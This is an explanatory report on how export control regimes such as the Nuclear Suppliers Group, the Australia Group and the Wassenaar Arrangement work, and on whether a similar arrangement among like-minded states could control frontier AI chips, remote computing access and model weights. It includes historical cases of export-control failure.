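# Export control regimes among like-minded states as a model for frontier AI

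## What are export control regimes, and why apply them to frontier AI?

An export control regime is an informal group of supplier states that agree which sensitive goods should need a government licence before export, and that implement the agreement through their own national laws. There are four today. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975) covers nuclear materials, equipment and technology. The Australia Group (1985) covers goods that could help make chemical or biological weapons, the Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) covers missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, and the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) covers conventional arms and closely related civilian technology. All four decide by consensus, so a single member can block a proposal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) noted in June 2026 that many states outside the groups also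 use the groups' control lists as a reference.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit Chinese companies' supply of the chips that train and run such models, and its restrictions have often gone well beyond what the regimes agreed. Like-minded states could instead try to act together through an arrangement modeled on the older regimes. Could such an arrangement limit the spread of dangerous AI capability, and what would its downsides be?

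### One machine tool, sold abroad

Computer-guided milling machines cut metal to very fine tolerances. One customer may use such a machine to make hip implants, while another could use it to make missile parts. This makes the machine a dual-use item, meaning a good, piece of software or technology with both civilian and military uses.

Before the firm ships the machine, it checks a control list. The list describes items by technical parameters, such as how many axes a machine tool moves along and how accurately. Governments revise these descriptions as technology spreads. In 2012, for example, the Wassenaar members relaxed their controls on machine tools, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*. If the machine fits the description, the firm applies to its own government for a licence, and officials weigh the buyer, the destination and the declared use.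 For some destinations they apply a presumption of denial, meaning they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve.

If the machine is slightly too imprecise to be on the list, the firm can normally ship it without a licence. But under a catch-all control, the firm needs a licence even for an unlisted item if it knows, or its government tells it, that the customer intends a dangerous end use.

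Two years later the buyer sells the machine to a company in a third country, which makes the second shipment a re-export. If the machine falls under US jurisdiction, US law covers both re-exports and transfers between two owners inside the same foreign country. When the machine ends up with a user or in a place that the licence does not allow, officials call this diversion.

Knowledge can be exported without the machine. If the firm's American office shows controlled design drawings to an engineer who is a foreign national, US law treats this as an export to the engineer's country, known as a deemed export, even though nothing has crossed a border.

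### Four ways to control trade

A state can write such rules alone. The United States has done so for advanced semiconductors since 2018, and China has done so since 2023 for critical minerals and the technology to process them. A government acting alone can move fast and needs nobody's consent. But the buyer may find another supplier, and the targeted state may retaliate.

A plurilateral arrangement is an agreement among a chosen group of states. It deals with other suppliers by including them in the group, and it works best when the members hold most of the world's supply. Its weakness is resentment among the states left out. According to SIPRI, India and Mexico long suspected the export control regimes of blocking transfers of advanced technology, and later sought to join them.

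A near-universal treaty, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, puts almost every state under the same legal duty, but that convention has no inspectorate. Other treaties include inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectors. Inspection gives states more assurance, but they have to let outsiders in, and inspectors need something they can measure.

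The regimes are plurilateral hybrids. Their members write common rules, as treaty parties would, but each government enforces the rules itself, and its commitment to do so is political, not legal. NTI describes Wassenaar as a voluntary association with no formal mechanism to enforce compliance. An agreed list entry therefore has no legal effect until a government copies it into national law. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs dual-use export controls, does this. The Wassenaar members held their annual meeting in December 2017, and the American regulation that carried out its decisions, BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018), followed about ten months later, in October 2018. The European Union uses the regimes' lists as the basis of its own common list.

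Export control regimes have some basis in binding international law. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every state to maintain controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but it provides no comparable legal basis for controls on AI.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), a Cold War body that operated from 1950 until 31 March 1994. CoCom's 17 members were NATO countries plus Japan and Australia, and they used it specifically to keep militarily useful technology from communist states. Like Wassenaar, CoCom had no treaty or charter. About 30 staff ran it from an annex of the US embassy in Paris.

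CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet bloc broke up. In April 1993 the American and Russian presidents agreed to remove obstacles to Russia's trade in high technology, and that November CoCom's members began to negotiate a successor. They reached agreement in December 1995, and the new body, the Wassenaar Arrangement, adopted its founding document in July 1996. Much of the old system survived. CoCom's nuclear list went to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, its munitions list went to Wassenaar in a slightly different format, and a narrower dual-use list replaced its industrial list.

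Wassenaar's stated purpose is to prevent "destabilizing accumulations" of arms wherever they occur, and it names no adversary. It is open to any state that meets its criteria and now has 42 members. Russia, the former target, joined and so gained a say over the list, which it has used since 2022 to block new entries.

NTI lists the absence of a veto over list revisions as another difference. This is hard to reconcile with its statement that Wassenaar decides by consensus, since a single objection can then block an amendment. The loosening comes after the group agrees, because each government can decide whether to follow the decision.

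American chip controls are closer to CoCom than to Wassenaar because they single out companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Export controls have traditionally applied to all recipients alike, as SIPRI points out, whereas sanctions target a named state or user to change its behaviour. States setting up a regime for frontier AI would have to choose between these approaches. Naming China would make states that trade heavily with it hesitate to join, but without a named target, members would have to agree case by case on who is dangerous.

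### What there is to control in frontier AI

A control has to apply to something that goes into a dangerous capability, because exporters do not ship the capability itself. There are four main candidates.

Chipmaking equipment is the furthest upstream, above all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines of the Dutch company ASML, which print the finest circuit patterns. A country without such machines struggles to make advanced chips. In December 2024 the United States tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment with BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The foreign direct product rule, to which the title refers, places foreign-made items under US export law because American technology or equipment helped to make them.

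American rules on chip exports depend on the buyer's nationality as well as the destination, so a Chinese company cannot avoid them by taking delivery at a foreign subsidiary. Industry began to doubt whether this was still true after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. In June 2026 BIS confirmed that the buyer's nationality still matters, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026).

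A company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, usually for a fee, without receiving the hardware. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that, as a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers of AI chips, and data centres were built there to serve customers in China.

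A rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. BIS (2026) announced it as a way to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments. Anyone who exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from the listed countries. BIS can also trigger the requirement by notifying a party of the risk (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Catch-all controls use the same two triggers, knowledge and official notice, but this rule applies them to items already on the list.

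The last item is model weights, the learned numbers that define a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, and anyone with access to the weights can copy them as a file. The AI Diffusion Rule created a list entry, 4E091, for certain weights. BIS never enforced that rule, and the November 2026 measure deleted the entry, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) sets out. American export law controls the machines that produce weights, but it has had no dedicated entry for the weights themselves since 19 November 2026.

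### How to measure a chip

A control list needs numbers, and for AI chips the main one is total processing performance, or TPP. The official definition, as it stands in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. Neural network computation consists largely of this step. The formula doubles MacTOPS because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS usually matches the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length offsets that advantage.

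Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, illustrates how to calculate TPP and a possible mistake in doing so. An early datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) gives 2,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits for the faster version of the chip. An asterisk indicates that this figure assumes sparsity, a technique for skipping zeros in the data. Without sparsity, the figure is half as high, so someone who overlooked the asterisk would calculate double the correct TPP. Another NVIDIA datasheet gives the more exact figure of 1,979. Half of that is 989.5, and 989.5 × 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. The 8-bit figures lead to the same result (3,958 ÷ 2 × 8).

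In the February 2025 text, the strictest entry for chips, 3A090.a, begins at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. The entry also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's applicable die area in square millimetres, which is roughly the area of silicon that carries its logic circuits. BIS introduced this test in October 2023 to stop buyers from using many smaller chips instead, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023).

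If a designer cut an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold. But each would also have a quarter of the silicon, so its performance density would be the same as the H100's. To get below the density threshold of 5.92, the designer would have to spread the four chips over a total of about 2,670 square millimetres and pay for silicon that adds no performance. Even then, a companion entry, 3A090.b, would cover the chips unless their density was below 1.6. Below 4,800 TPP, both entries apply only to chips designed or marketed for data centres.

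American policy now uses the same unit to set other thresholds. In January 2026 BIS moved to case-by-case review of certain exports to China of chips below 21,000 TPP, with a separate cap on memory bandwidth. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit for remote access is 12,000,000 TPP in total, whether in one data centre or across several that work together. By the arithmetic above, this is about 758 H100s. TechCrunch calculated about 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

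### Why borrow the regime model, and what it might cost

TPP measures how fast a chip could run, which is only an indirect guide to what a model trained on it can do. The case for using it anyway is that the alternatives are harder to regulate. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, summarizes the argument from earlier research that computing power has three useful properties. It is detectable, because large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, excludable, because suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and quantifiable. Data and algorithms are much harder to detect, withhold or quantify.

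Excludability depends on suppliers acting together, which a regime would help them do. Few places make advanced chips, so a small group could cover most of the supply, although Ansari warns that this concentration may not last. States could also agree on a common control list much sooner than they could put a treaty with inspection into practice, because the treaty would need ways to verify what chips are doing. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop meters built into the chip, plus four more years before enough chips carry them.

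Chip controls are weakest after the sale. They work only if someone can confirm who is using the hardware, notice diversion through third countries, and stop a barred company from assembling the same computing power from rented or weaker chips. Ansari finds that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for some of these rentals, but it relies on exporters and data centres to ask their customers the right questions.

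China has already answered American technology restrictions with its own controls on critical minerals, which disrupted civilian and military supply chains, including Europe's. SIPRI also fears that controls aimed at particular rivals will discredit the regimes that slow the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. This is a judgement, not a measured effect, and SIPRI wants the regimes to survive. But the regimes rely on voluntary cooperation, and a government that comes to see export controls as a weapon in somebody else's trade war has less reason to cooperate, even on controlling centrifuge parts and nerve-agent ingredients.

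## How do the three regimes keep national controls aligned?

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement each decide their own licence applications, and the regimes cannot order them to refuse or allow a sale. Within each regime, members share a list of items, guidelines for judging applications, and a channel for telling one another about refusals. The regimes differ most in what a member must do when it wants to approve a sale that another member has refused, and in whether anyone inspects the place where the goods end up.

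### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

India's 1974 test of a nuclear device showed that a country could misuse nuclear technology received for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier states (Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) began meeting in London the next year, and other governments soon joined them. According to the group's own history, published in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), some states at these meetings were not parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

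An older body, the Zangger Committee, had dealt with nuclear exports since 1971, but its task was to interpret the treaty's export clause, which does not cover dual-use goods. The committee is as informal as the regimes. Its understandings "have no status in international law", according to a document reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

The suppliers published their first guidelines in 1978, covering only items made for nuclear use, and the group was then inactive until 1991. In the early 1990s it emerged that one treaty member with a secret weapons programme had bought dual-use items, which the guidelines did not cover, and used them to build equipment that the guidelines controlled. The group responded at a 1992 meeting in Warsaw with a second set of guidelines, covering dual-use items, and a system for reporting refusals.

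The NSG therefore has two lists. The Trigger List covers nuclear material and equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it. Supplying these items triggers a requirement that the receiving country have safeguards, the IAEA's system of inspections and accounting for nuclear material. The second list covers dual-use items such as machine tools, vibration test systems and beryllium. Members word its entries narrowly and limit them to items they consider significant and controllable.

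The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 member governments, including Russia and China, and has admitted no new members since 2013. All members meet at a yearly plenary to make decisions. The chair rotates, usually every year, and Argentina held it for 2025–26. The group has no formal secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes documents and keeps the records, the United States runs the information-sharing system, and Germany hosts the website. Between plenaries, a Consultative Group discusses the guidelines and lists. It can ask a Technical Experts Group, created in 2013, whether an entry is out of date or a new technology is missing. The current guidelines came out on 21 April 2026 (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026) and bring together list changes from the previous three years.

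### The Australia Group

In early 1984, a United Nations investigation found that the makers of chemical weapons used in the Iran–Iraq War had obtained chemicals, equipment and materials from several Western states. *The multilateral export control regimes*, Brockmann and Héau's chapter in SIPRI's yearbook, says this finding prompted the creation of the Australia Group. Australia brought together 14 other countries and the European Commission in 1985, and they agreed on a common list of chemicals and equipment. In the early 1990s, after evidence that dual-use materials had reached biological weapons programmes, the members added pathogens, toxins and the equipment to produce them.

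The Australia Group now has 43 members: 42 countries and the European Union, which votes in its own right. Russia and China are not members. India was the last to join, in 2018. Australia holds the chair permanently and runs a small secretariat inside its foreign ministry. *Australia Group*, a chapter the secretariat wrote for the World Trade Organization, describes two meetings a year, one in plenary and one between plenaries, and three sets of experts. One set works on the control lists, another compares enforcement cases, and a third looks for new technologies that could help a weapons programme.

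The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) require a member to refuse an export if it judges that the buyer intends a listed item for a chemical or biological weapons programme or for terrorism, or if it sees a significant risk of diversion. Officials consider whether the stated use makes sense for that buyer, who the middlemen are, whether another government has refused the same buyer before, and how good the receiving country's own export controls are. Exporters also cannot get around the list by selling a complete plant designed to make a weapons agent, or by shipping a listed component inside an unlisted product if the component is the main part and the buyer could feasibly remove it.

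### The Wassenaar Arrangement

When CoCom ended in 1994, its members agreed to keep applying its lists nationally until they had set up a successor. Russia and four other former communist states joined the negotiations in September 1995, three months before the participants agreed to create the Wassenaar Arrangement, so its rules had to suit those five states too. The first plenary, in April 1996, broke off because participants could not reach consensus. It resumed in July, when 33 founding states adopted the "Initial Elements", the document that still sets out how the arrangement works.

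The July 2014 text in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) gives members a great deal of freedom, because they apply every measure "on the basis of national discretion". A footnote records that Russia and Ukraine regard the dual-use list as a reference list for selecting goods that could contribute to making weapons. France had the same reservation until 2009, when it asked to be removed from the footnote.

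Wassenaar's lists are much longer than those of the other two groups. The munitions list has 22 main entries. The dual-use list contains more than 1,000 items in nine categories, including electronics and computers, according to the arrangement's secretariat in the WTO's *Wassenaar Arrangement on Export Controls for Conventional Arms*. Two annexes, the Sensitive List and the Very Sensitive List, cover the dual-use items that need closer attention.

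Wassenaar has a standing secretariat in Vienna, and its plenary normally meets every December. An Experts Group prepares changes to the control lists, a General Working Group handles policy, and licensing and enforcement officers meet once a year, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page. South Korea took over the chair for 2026. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members at the 2025 plenary revised entries for lasers, cameras and ceramic composites, among others, and deleted entries for certain temperature sensors and underwater lights because these no longer had military significance.

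### From a list change to a refused licence

Dipropylamine is an industrial chemical that can also be used to make chemical weapons. The process of adding it to the control lists shows how the system works.

A change to a control list starts with a proposal, which national technical experts discuss. They check whether the entry would be relevant, appropriate and enforceable, the three tests that the Australia Group applies to its lists. They also have to consider how much ordinary trade the entry would affect. If no member objects, the change passes. At their June 2023 plenary in Paris, the Australia Group's members agreed to add dipropylamine to their list of chemical weapons ingredients.

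The new entry took effect in the United States on 23 December 2024, according to *Export controls on chemicals and biological agents updated*, a notice from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That was more than 18 months after the plenary, partly because the Bureau of Industry and Security used a single rule to carry out the decisions of four Australia Group meetings.

Changes to nuclear controls have taken longer to put into effect. In 2014 the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that implemented, among other things, a decision the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) had taken in 2005. It also covered a December 2009 change that members had approved by silence, a procedure in which a proposal passes between meetings unless somebody objects. A later American rule combined NSG decisions of June 2019 and June 2022, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export regulations revised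 to reflect nuclear group changes* reports, so the 2019 changes took more than three years to reach American law. The NSG acknowledges that timing varies among members and encourages them to act promptly.

During such gaps, exporters in one member state may need a licence for an item that competitors elsewhere can ship without one. The delay is a temporary nuisance for a chemical, whose properties never change, but a performance threshold for AI chips could be obsolete by the time the slowest member adopted it.

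The European Union's common list shortens the process for its members. The preamble to the EU's 2009 dual-use regulation, since replaced, required updates to that list to conform to the commitments members had accepted in the regimes (European Union, 2014). Britain, now outside the EU, prints a code letter beneath each entry in its list that comes from a regime, with A for the Australia Group, N and T for the two NSG lists, and W for Wassenaar (UK government, 2025).

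Suppose a German company applies for a licence to ship dipropylamine, now listed in EU law, to a trading firm outside the group. The trader says that a pesticide factory will use the chemical but cannot produce a certificate from the factory. German officials see a significant risk of diversion and refuse the licence. Germany then tells the other members about the refusal in a denial notification.

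For sensitive items, Wassenaar's published template for such a message includes the item's number on the control list, a short description, the quantity, the names and addresses of the buyer and any middlemen, the stated use, and the reason for the refusal. The notification is useful because a refused trader is likely to try somewhere else.

### Approving what another member refused

The trader now orders the same chemical from an Italian supplier. If the Italian authorities approve the sale, the German company loses the order and the trader still gets the chemical. After a few such cases, Germany would have little reason to refuse similar sales. The no-undercut rule is meant to prevent this.

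Under the Australia Group guidelines, once Germany has refused an export, Italy can license an essentially identical one "only … after consultations with that participant". This rule applies until the refusal expires or Germany withdraws it. For chemicals and biological agents, "essentially identical" means the same substance. For equipment, it means the same or similar specifications and performance, sold to the same consignee (the party that receives the goods). A refused equipment buyer may therefore avoid the rule by ordering through a new front company.

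Consultation lets Germany explain what it knows about the trader, which may include information Italy lacks. Germany has no veto, however. The guidelines leave the decision to each government's "sole and sovereign judgment", so Italy can still approve the sale.

The NSG has a similar rule for dual-use items. In 1992 its members adopted procedures to ensure that no member approves a transfer that another has refused "without first consulting with the State that issued the notification", according to the history circulated by the IAEA. An earlier revision of the NSG's Trigger List guidelines, published by the IAEA, also calls for restraint in sensitive nuclear exports to any state that has entities under active denial notifications from more than one member.

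Wassenaar requires members to notify each other after approving certain sales, rather than consult beforehand. The Initial Elements provide that a denial notification "will not impose an obligation on other Participating States to deny similar transfers". But if a member approves a sale essentially identical to one that another member refused during the previous three years, it must tell all the others, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60.

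If Canada refuses a licence for a Sensitive List item on 1 March, it has until 30 April to inform the other members. If Japan approves the same sale on 10 May, it has until 9 July to report the approval, by which time the goods may already be in use.

Even this duty covers only the Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists. For all other dual-use items, members report their refusals in batches twice a year. The template for these reports includes the destination country, the item, the number of licences and units, and the reason, but not the buyer's name. A licensing officer in Tokyo who reads that Canada refused two lasers for a certain country cannot tell whether the buyer is the same one named in the application under review.

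Twice a year, Wassenaar's members tell each other about licences granted or transfers made for sensitive items, and about their deliveries of major conventional arms. Information sharing in the other groups centres on refusals. Wassenaar's reports can reveal a build-up of weapons or technology over time, but they come too late to affect a particular sale.

Wassenaar's rule is looser for practical reasons. The regime covers many goods with large civilian markets, and requiring consultation before each disputed sale would slow a lot of harmless trade. Its founders also needed wording that both the former CoCom members and Russia could accept. But Wassenaar is the regime that covers electronics and computers, so AI chips would come under the weakest of the three undercutting rules, and only if members put them on one of the sensitive lists.

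Copying the Australia Group's stricter wording would leave another gap, because its no-undercut rule does not apply to refusals under catch-all controls, which governments rely on when an item is too new to be listed. The Australia Group and the NSG encourage members to share information about catch-all refusals but do not require a second supplier to consult the one that refused.

### Where inspection enters

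For items on the Trigger List, the NSG relies on inspections by the IAEA, a separate body. Before a member authorizes an export, it should obtain formal assurances from the receiving government, including a promise not to pass on the most sensitive items without the supplier's consent. Since 1992 members have also required full-scope safeguards, meaning that a country without recognized nuclear weapons status must accept IAEA safeguards on all its current and future nuclear activities, not just on the imported reactor or fuel.

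This gives suppliers information they could not easily gather themselves, since the IAEA's inspectors keep checking after the sale. It also prevents suppliers from competing for customers by asking for fewer checks. In 2005 the members added a procedure for individual governments to suspend nuclear transfers to countries that break their safeguards agreements. They also decided that suppliers and buyers should plan for substitute safeguards in case the IAEA can no longer do its work in a country.

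Members can also relax the condition, which is the group's main rule. In September 2008 they made an exception for India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. They agreed to permit nuclear exports to India's civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards, although India also had facilities that were not under safeguards. In return, India had undertaken to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and follow the NSG's guidelines.

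The NSG's requirements for dual-use items are looser. The 2016 version of the guidelines, published in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), treats a safeguards agreement as one of several factors for officials to weigh. The buyer must state how and where it will use the item and promise not to use it for nuclear explosives or in nuclear facilities outside safeguards. The guidelines don't provide for inspections to check, for example, that a precise machine tool sold to a car-parts factory is still there a year later.

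The Australia Group and Wassenaar have no partner like the IAEA for dual-use trade. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, but the Australia Group's guidelines treat the convention only as a factor in judging an export application and do not make supply depend on an inspection. Both groups rely on what buyers declare, what receiving governments promise and what members' own officials and intelligence services find out. An AI chip supplier would have no inspectorate to name in a supply condition like the NSG's.

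| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Australia Group | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | 48 governments, including Russia and China | 42 countries and the EU; neither Russia nor China | 42 countries, including Russia but not China |
| **Scope** | Nuclear items and related dual-use items | Chemical and biological weapons ingredients, agents and dual-use equipment | Conventional arms and more than 1,000 dual-use items |
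| **Decision rule** | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| **Approving what another member refused** | Consult first (dual-use items) | Consult first (listed items; catch-all refusals excluded) | Notify within 60 days of approval (sensitive items only) |
| **Information exchange** | Denial notifications; meetings on suspicious procurement | Denial notifications; meetings on weapons programmes and enforcement | Denials, sensitive dual-use transfers and arms deliveries |
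| **Verification** | IAEA safeguards as a condition for Trigger List items; buyers' assurances for dual-use items | No inspection partner for dual-use trade | No inspection partner |

### States that follow the rules from outside

A government can adopt a regime's rules without becoming a member. The NSG calls such states adherents. They declare in a letter to the head of the IAEA that they will follow the NSG's guidelines. Six states have done so: Israel in 2004, India, Pakistan and Namibia in 2016, Jordan in 2017 and the United Arab Emirates in 2022. Israel, India and Pakistan have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the guidelines can reach governments outside the treaty.

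Adherents receive little in return. Nobody in the NSG verifies their declarations, and adherence brings no rights or privileges, although members consider it if the state later applies to join. The Missile Technology Control Regime, by contrast, invites its adherents to technical meetings and briefs them on list changes. The Australia Group has one adherent, Kazakhstan, which made its declaration in 2015. Brockmann and Héau caution that this number is a poor measure of how far the group's standards have spread, since other countries adopt versions of its list without a formal declaration. Wassenaar has no observer category but briefs outside governments and encourages them to apply its standards.

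Outsiders, who had no part in writing the rules, still object to them. In 2023 China, though a member of the NSG, complained at the United Nations that the regimes unduly restrict developing countries' access to technology for peaceful purposes, and several developing states followed it. The NSG answers that its members have refused few exports to parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Outsiders have limited means of checking the suppliers' own account because the suppliers' discussions are confidential.

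UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which since 2004 has obliged all states to have controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, gives governments a further reason to use the lists. Instead of writing such controls from scratch, a government can adopt the NSG's and the Australia Group's lists, which are public and which technical experts keep up to date. The resolution supports Wassenaar much less because it does not cover conventional arms or dual-use goods in general. Ignoring Wassenaar's entries for electronics and computers does not by itself breach the resolution.

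## How well have the regimes worked without inspectors?

Export controls have more documented failures than successes, partly because a weapon that nobody built leaves little evidence. Some failures happened because officials did not notice a forbidden sale, and inspectors might have helped. Others happened in the open, and the other members did not penalize the seller.

### Why suppliers undercut each other

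An example with invented numbers illustrates the incentive problem. Suppose two countries, A and B, can each supply a machine that a third country wants for a weapons programme. If only one sells, it earns 10, and if both sell, each earns 5. Once the buyer has the machine, A and B each lose 8 in security, whoever sold it.

| | **B refuses** | **B sells** |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −8, B gets 2 |
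| **A sells** | A gets 2, B gets −8 | A gets −3, B gets −3 |

If B refuses, A does better by selling (2 instead of 0). If B sells, A still does better by selling (−3 instead of −8), because the harm will happen anyway. B faces the same choice, so both sell and each ends up with −3, although each would have got 0 if both had refused.

Suppose that a state seen to sell loses another 3 in trade or reputation. Selling alone then brings −1, so neither country has a reason to break a joint refusal. But if B is already selling, A still prefers to join in (−6 instead of −8). Joint refusal and joint selling are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each country expects of the other. With these numbers, A does better by selling if it thinks B is more than one-third likely to sell. A denial notification helps because it lets A know that B has refused.

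A penalty above 2 deters a lone seller, but deterring a country from joining an existing trade takes a penalty above 5. The penalty also has to be likely. If A has only a 50% chance of being detected, the expected penalty falls from 3 to 1.5, which is too low to deter it from selling alone.

### The propeller machines

On paper, CoCom, Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, had a stronger safeguard against undercutting than today's regimes, because members needed unanimous consent to sell the more sensitive items it controlled to the Soviet bloc. But each government decided for itself whether to submit a sale for approval (Wrubel 1989, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*).

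In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then changed its mind because comparable presses were available from France, and asked CoCom for an exception. Investigators found that the French had already exported theirs without asking CoCom. CoCom still turned down the American request because France never admitted the sale, and Cyril Bath lost the order.

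CoCom's best-known failure began in 1980, when a Soviet trade organisation sought machines that could cut quieter submarine propellers. A spy ring had revealed that the US Navy was tracking Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba, agreed to sell four milling machines that moved along nine axes at once, and the Norwegian state-owned company Kongsberg agreed to supply the computers to guide them. CoCom prohibited the sale of machines with three or more such axes, but the Japanese and Norwegian governments approved the exports. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine had told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model to a civilian plant in Leningrad, and Kongsberg had said its computers were for this simpler machine.

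No Japanese official noticed that the machines leaving the country were not the ones on the licence. Toshiba Machine sold four more in 1983, disguised as drilling machines. Western governments apparently learned of the sales only in 1985. In one account, an employee of a trading firm involved in the deal wrote to CoCom after trying to blackmail his colleagues. In another, the US Defense Department inferred the sales from several clues, including quieter submarines. People inside the company had known much earlier. According to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, a report by Toshiba's own law firm described stifled whistle-blowers and burned records.

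Estimates of the damage vary too widely to be much use. A Pentagon official thought the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25–30 billion to respond. King's College London found claims from $1 billion to $100 billion. Toshiba said its workers had seen French propeller-milling machines in the Soviet Union in 1983. A US government source quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* (1987) replied that the submarines went quiet only after Toshiba's machines arrived. The timing suggests the machines helped, but Wrubel notes that the Soviet Union was also making its own advances.

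CoCom had no power to punish anyone, so governments imposed the penalties. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of over $100 million, more than three times the value of both sales. The US Senate added a ban of up to five years on Toshiba imports to its trade bill. Norway, which had six export-licensing officials, closed Kongsberg's trading company. Japan planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. A US government paper in the CIA's archive argued against making trade sanctions mandatory and called the improvements in national controls more effective. The penalties were heavy, but the sellers had gone undetected for about four years.

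### Iraq's chemicals and Khan's centrifuges

The Australia Group first met in 1985 to stop the trade that had supplied Iraq's chemical weapons programme. At the time, international law banned the use of chemical weapons but not their possession. Ford (2022), a former US assistant secretary of state, points out in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* that both superpowers had them. In March 1988 Iraq killed thousands of people with chemical weapons in the Kurdish town of Halabja.

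So three years of coordinated controls had not ended the programme. It is harder to tell whether they had made it smaller. Iraq could have used old stocks, made more of its own ingredients or found suppliers outside the group, and only a year-by-year record of its purchases could distinguish between these explanations. The programme ended after Iraq's defeat in 1991, when UN inspectors oversaw the destruction of its remaining stocks. The inspectors had far more access than any export control regime could offer.

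A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, obtained designs for uranium centrifuges while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s, and later ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship, the BBC China, carrying centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory to Libya through Dubai. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

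Neither Pakistan nor Malaysia belonged to the NSG, so no member had the chance to refuse an export application for the Malaysian parts. McGoldrick's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* lists transfers by non-members such as Pakistan and North Korea among the developments that threatened the group's relevance. The Carnegie Endowment (2013), an American think tank, expected the problem to grow as more nuclear trade passed through middlemen in countries that could not control it.

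The NSG added a catch-all clause in 2004, the same year the Security Council passed Resolution 1540. Both measures came after the breach, as the Australia Group was formed after Iraq's purchases. Export controls may still have helped with Libya by forcing it to buy from a smuggling network that intelligence services could watch, but Iran and North Korea kept what they had bought.

### Sales in the open

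Members of the NSG have departed from their main rule, full-scope safeguards, both with and without the group's agreement. In 2008 they agreed to exempt India. Sood writes in *India and non-proliferation export control regimes* that India had considered itself a target of such controls during the Cold War, and that the exemption encouraged it to seek membership in all four regimes. It has since joined all of them except the NSG. The exemption thus drew an important supplier towards the common rules, but it also let India keep its nuclear weapons.

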